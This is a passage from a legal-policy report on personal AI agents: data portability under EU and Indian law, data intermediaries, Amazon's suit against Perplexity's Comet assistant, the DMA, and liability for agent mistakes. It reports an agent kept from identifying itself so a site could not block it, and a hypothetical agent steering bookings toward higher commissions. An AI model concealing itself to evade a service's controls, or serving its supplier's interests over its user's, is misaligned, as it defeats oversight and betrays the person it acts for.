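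A company normally has a month to respond to a data request, so the traveller can't use an ordinary request to give an agent current information during a booking. Companies also have no general duty to make their systems work with anyone else's. Fenwick and colleagues call the result "Portability Impossibility".

Several newer EU laws go further for particular kinds of data:

- **Connected devices:** The Data Act lets users get the data that their devices generate, or have it sent to someone they choose. Access must be free and, where relevant and feasible, continuous and in real time. It applies whether or not the company holding the data dominates its market, but devices made by small businesses are generally exempt.
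- **Large platforms:** Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers" must provide free, continuous access to data that users supply or generate. Users can authorise someone else to collect it.
- **Health records:** The European Health Data Space, which entered into force in March 2025 and will apply in stages, gives patients immediate access to certain electronic records without charge.

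Fenwick and colleagues argue that portability law still favours companies. In their view, it treats data as something that moves between providers, with the person approving the transfer but never really holding the data. They want people to be free to gather all their data in a private space under their own "dominion and control", where personal AI could use it. They rank three models by how much power each gives the individual: people can give consent to separate companies, rely on an intermediary that mainly serves organisations, or hold the data themselves.

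They are right about the practical obstacles, but less right about the law's basic idea. Article 20 allows people to receive the data themselves, so the traveller can already put it in a pod. Even with a stronger right to hold data, the old company would also keep its copy unless the traveller could have it erased. And a company with thousands of similar customers could make much the same guess about the traveller's budget again.

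### EU rules for data intermediaries

The EU also regulates some of the organisations that could stand between people and services. The Data Governance Act of 2022 covers "data intermediation services", which help people or organisations share data with others who want to use it. The category includes services that help individuals make their personal data available, and data cooperatives. A provider must notify a national authority before it starts, and then follow rules that include these:

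- It can't use the data for its own purposes, only to make it available to those who are allowed to use it.
- It must run the service through a separate legal entity, so a bank can't simply run it as one of its departments.
- It can't make its prices for companies depend on whether they buy its other services.
- It can use records of activity, such as times and locations, only to develop the intermediation service.
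- When it helps individuals exercise their rights, it must act in their best interests and advise them about how others intend to use their data.

These rules would stop a booking company from offering travellers a data store and using the contents to rank its hotels. They would also affect a bank that wanted to distribute Inrupt's Charlie, if Charlie's vault counted as an intermediation service. But they contain little about commissions. The ban on using data for other purposes doesn't stop an intermediary from charging the companies that receive the data, so an intermediary that connects travellers with hotels could still earn more from some hotels than from others.

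An AI agent that only searches and books may not be covered, because the law is about arranging for data to be shared and such an agent may share very little. The half-commission agent that chose the Bica over the Alfama could have used the traveller's data for exactly the purpose the traveller wanted and still made a bad choice.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing these rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would move them into the Data Act and make registration voluntary. A provider that registered could keep its intermediation service functionally separate from its other business instead of setting up a separate company. That would be cheaper for small providers, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether data was kept out of the provider's other business. People would also have to look for registered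 providers, since unregistered ones wouldn't have to follow the same rules.

The package would also require websites to respect automatic signals about a person's privacy choices, which a browser or an agent could send on every visit. But companies could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if they showed that someone was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. A company might use that argument against a data trust that sent requests for thousands of members to gain leverage in a negotiation. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, and they can change it first. Until then, the 2022 rules apply.

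### India's consent managers

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 creates an intermediary called a consent manager, which has a narrower job and stricter duties. It gives people one place to grant, review and withdraw consent to the use of their data, and it must register with the country's Data Protection Board. Detailed rules followed in November 2025.

A consent manager must be an Indian company with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees. It must act as a fiduciary for its users and avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want their data, including conflicts through its directors and senior managers. It can't subcontract its duties. Data may pass through its platform only in a form it can't read. It must record every consent that a user gives, refuses or withdraws, keep that record for at least seven years, and let the user see it.

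This fiduciary duty is clearer than the EU's best-interests rule, and the conflict rules come closer to banning the half-commission arrangement. But a consent manager that can't read the data can't tell that the asthma note matters for a hotel and the trip history doesn't. An AI agent has to read the data to be useful. Someone in India could use a consent manager to control permissions and a separate agent to choose hotels, but the agent wouldn't owe them the consent manager's duties.

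The consent manager scheme is due to start in November 2026, a year after the rules were published, so it is too early to judge how people use it. The closest precedent is in finance. Since 2021, companies called account aggregators have carried encrypted records between Indian financial institutions with the customer's consent, for example to a lender considering a loan. Like consent managers, they can't read the records they carry. As with Flemish diplomas, the recipient takes part because it needs a trustworthy document that another organisation holds.

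### May a service refuse a user's agent?

These rules all concern data about the traveller. An agent also needs access to the hotels' services, which a hotel may not want to give. In the United States, the main test of whether a service can refuse an agent access is Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account.

Before the browser's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it wouldn't authorise the company's AI products to use its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of taking steps to conceal the assistant's activity and argued that openness protects customers' data. Amazon sued in November under two anti-hacking laws, the federal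 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its Californian counterpart.

In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes the judge's view that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused it about a week later and cancelled it on 4 August.

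The appeals court's decision depended on how Perplexity's assistant works, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, and the user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had accessed its site without authorization. They were also unimpressed by Amazon's argument that the assistant might not find customers the best price or product.

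The ruling is narrow. It concerns a temporary order under only the two anti-hacking laws, and the judges left open claims based on contract or other kinds of wrongdoing. The result could differ for an agent that acts more independently or contacts a shop directly from its maker's servers. This gives developers a legal reason to send traffic through the user's computer, but doing so doesn't necessarily keep the user's data there. Comet still sends screenshots of the user's account to Perplexity.

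An agent that compares hotels without logging in may have a stronger position. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* cites a case in which LinkedIn tried to block a company that collected public profiles. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the public parts of a website have no limits on access. On that basis, the agent could read public room prices, though it might have to log in to see members' prices or make a booking.

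Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the terms they had agreed to.

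Users might share some of Amazon's complaints about Muse. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products that don't reflect their history, but bypassing those pages may be the main reason someone wants an independent agent. Amazon compares agents with online travel agencies, which it says respect an airline's decision about whether to take part. That comparison fits a company that resells tickets better than it fits a traveller who asks software to click on their behalf.

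So in the United States a service can still refuse an agent in practice. The ruling removed one legal means of stopping agents, but it didn't require Amazon to let any in, and Amazon can block software without a court's permission. A service's terms may also bind its customers. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue users instead. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules.

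### Access under the Digital Markets Act

EU law does more to make large companies open their services to agents, but it doesn't give agents a general right to shop there. The DMA applies only to designated gatekeepers' core services, which include Amazon's marketplace and, since 2024, Booking.com. A traveller's agent could use the DMA's portability right to continuously collect the traveller's past bookings and searches from Booking.com. That right covers data about the user's own activity, so it wouldn't oblige Booking.com to send a complete list of hotels in Lisbon or to accept a booking from the agent.

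The DMA's main interoperability duty for agents applies to operating systems and virtual assistants. A gatekeeper that controls one of these must give other companies access, free of charge, to the same hardware and software features that its own services use, though it may take measures to protect the system's integrity. This could let an independent agent work as well on a phone as the phone maker's own assistant. The agent would have no such right against a shop whose website it opened.

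The DMA also forbids gatekeepers to combine personal data from a core service with data from their other services unless the user consents. This limits the profile a platform can build of the traveller, even if the traveller has no data store or agent. A gatekeeper that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

If the agent does get in, it might tell a hotel about the traveller's divorce or book the damp basement. These mistakes raise different legal questions because one involves personal data and the other a purchase.

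The traveller can claim compensation for the disclosure under the GDPR from a controller or processor that broke the rules. A processor is liable only if it breached its own duties or went beyond the controller's instructions. If several companies are responsible for the same harm, each is liable to the traveller for all of it. For example, if a leak costs the traveller 1,000 euros, and the store's operator was 70% to blame and the agent's supplier 30%, the traveller can demand the full 1,000 from the supplier, which can then recover 700 from the operator. The traveller has to show that they suffered damage, but not how much of it each company caused.

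A company that runs an agent on its own servers will probably be a controller or processor. If the traveller runs the agent on a laptop with a downloaded model, there may be no such company, because the traveller's own use is exempt and the model's makers never handled the data. The hotel must still lawfully handle the data it received, but it didn't cause the disclosure, so the most private arrangement may leave the traveller with nobody to claim against.

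The traveller will usually have to pay for the purchase. The hotel sees an ordinary booking under the traveller's name and has no reason to know that the agent misunderstood. Kolt reports that American agency law treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The Ninth Circuit's description of Comet's assistant as a tool fits that view, although the court was interpreting only the anti-hacking laws. The principle also applies to companies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares.

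EU consumers can return many online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The man whose agent bought him a second identical snowboard could have returned it under this rule if it had come from a European online shop. The rule doesn't cover hotel rooms for specific dates, so the traveller would depend on the hotel's cancellation policy.

The traveller could instead claim against the agent's supplier. A contract claim depends on what the supplier promised, and many suppliers limit their liability in their terms. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. The traveller might have a claim under the directive if the damp basement caused an asthma attack and they could show that the agent was defective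 and that the defect led to the attack, but not if the agent merely chose a room worth 20 euros less to them.

If the law imposed a fiduciary duty on agents, as Hubbard proposes, commissions could make a claim easier to win. The traveller would then need to show that the supplier had a conflict of interest, not that its software was defective. Without such a duty, the claim would depend largely on records. A log like GAAP's would show whether the agent disclosed something the traveller had forbidden it to disclose, or followed a permission the traveller had given months earlier and forgotten. In the second case, the traveller would probably bear the loss.
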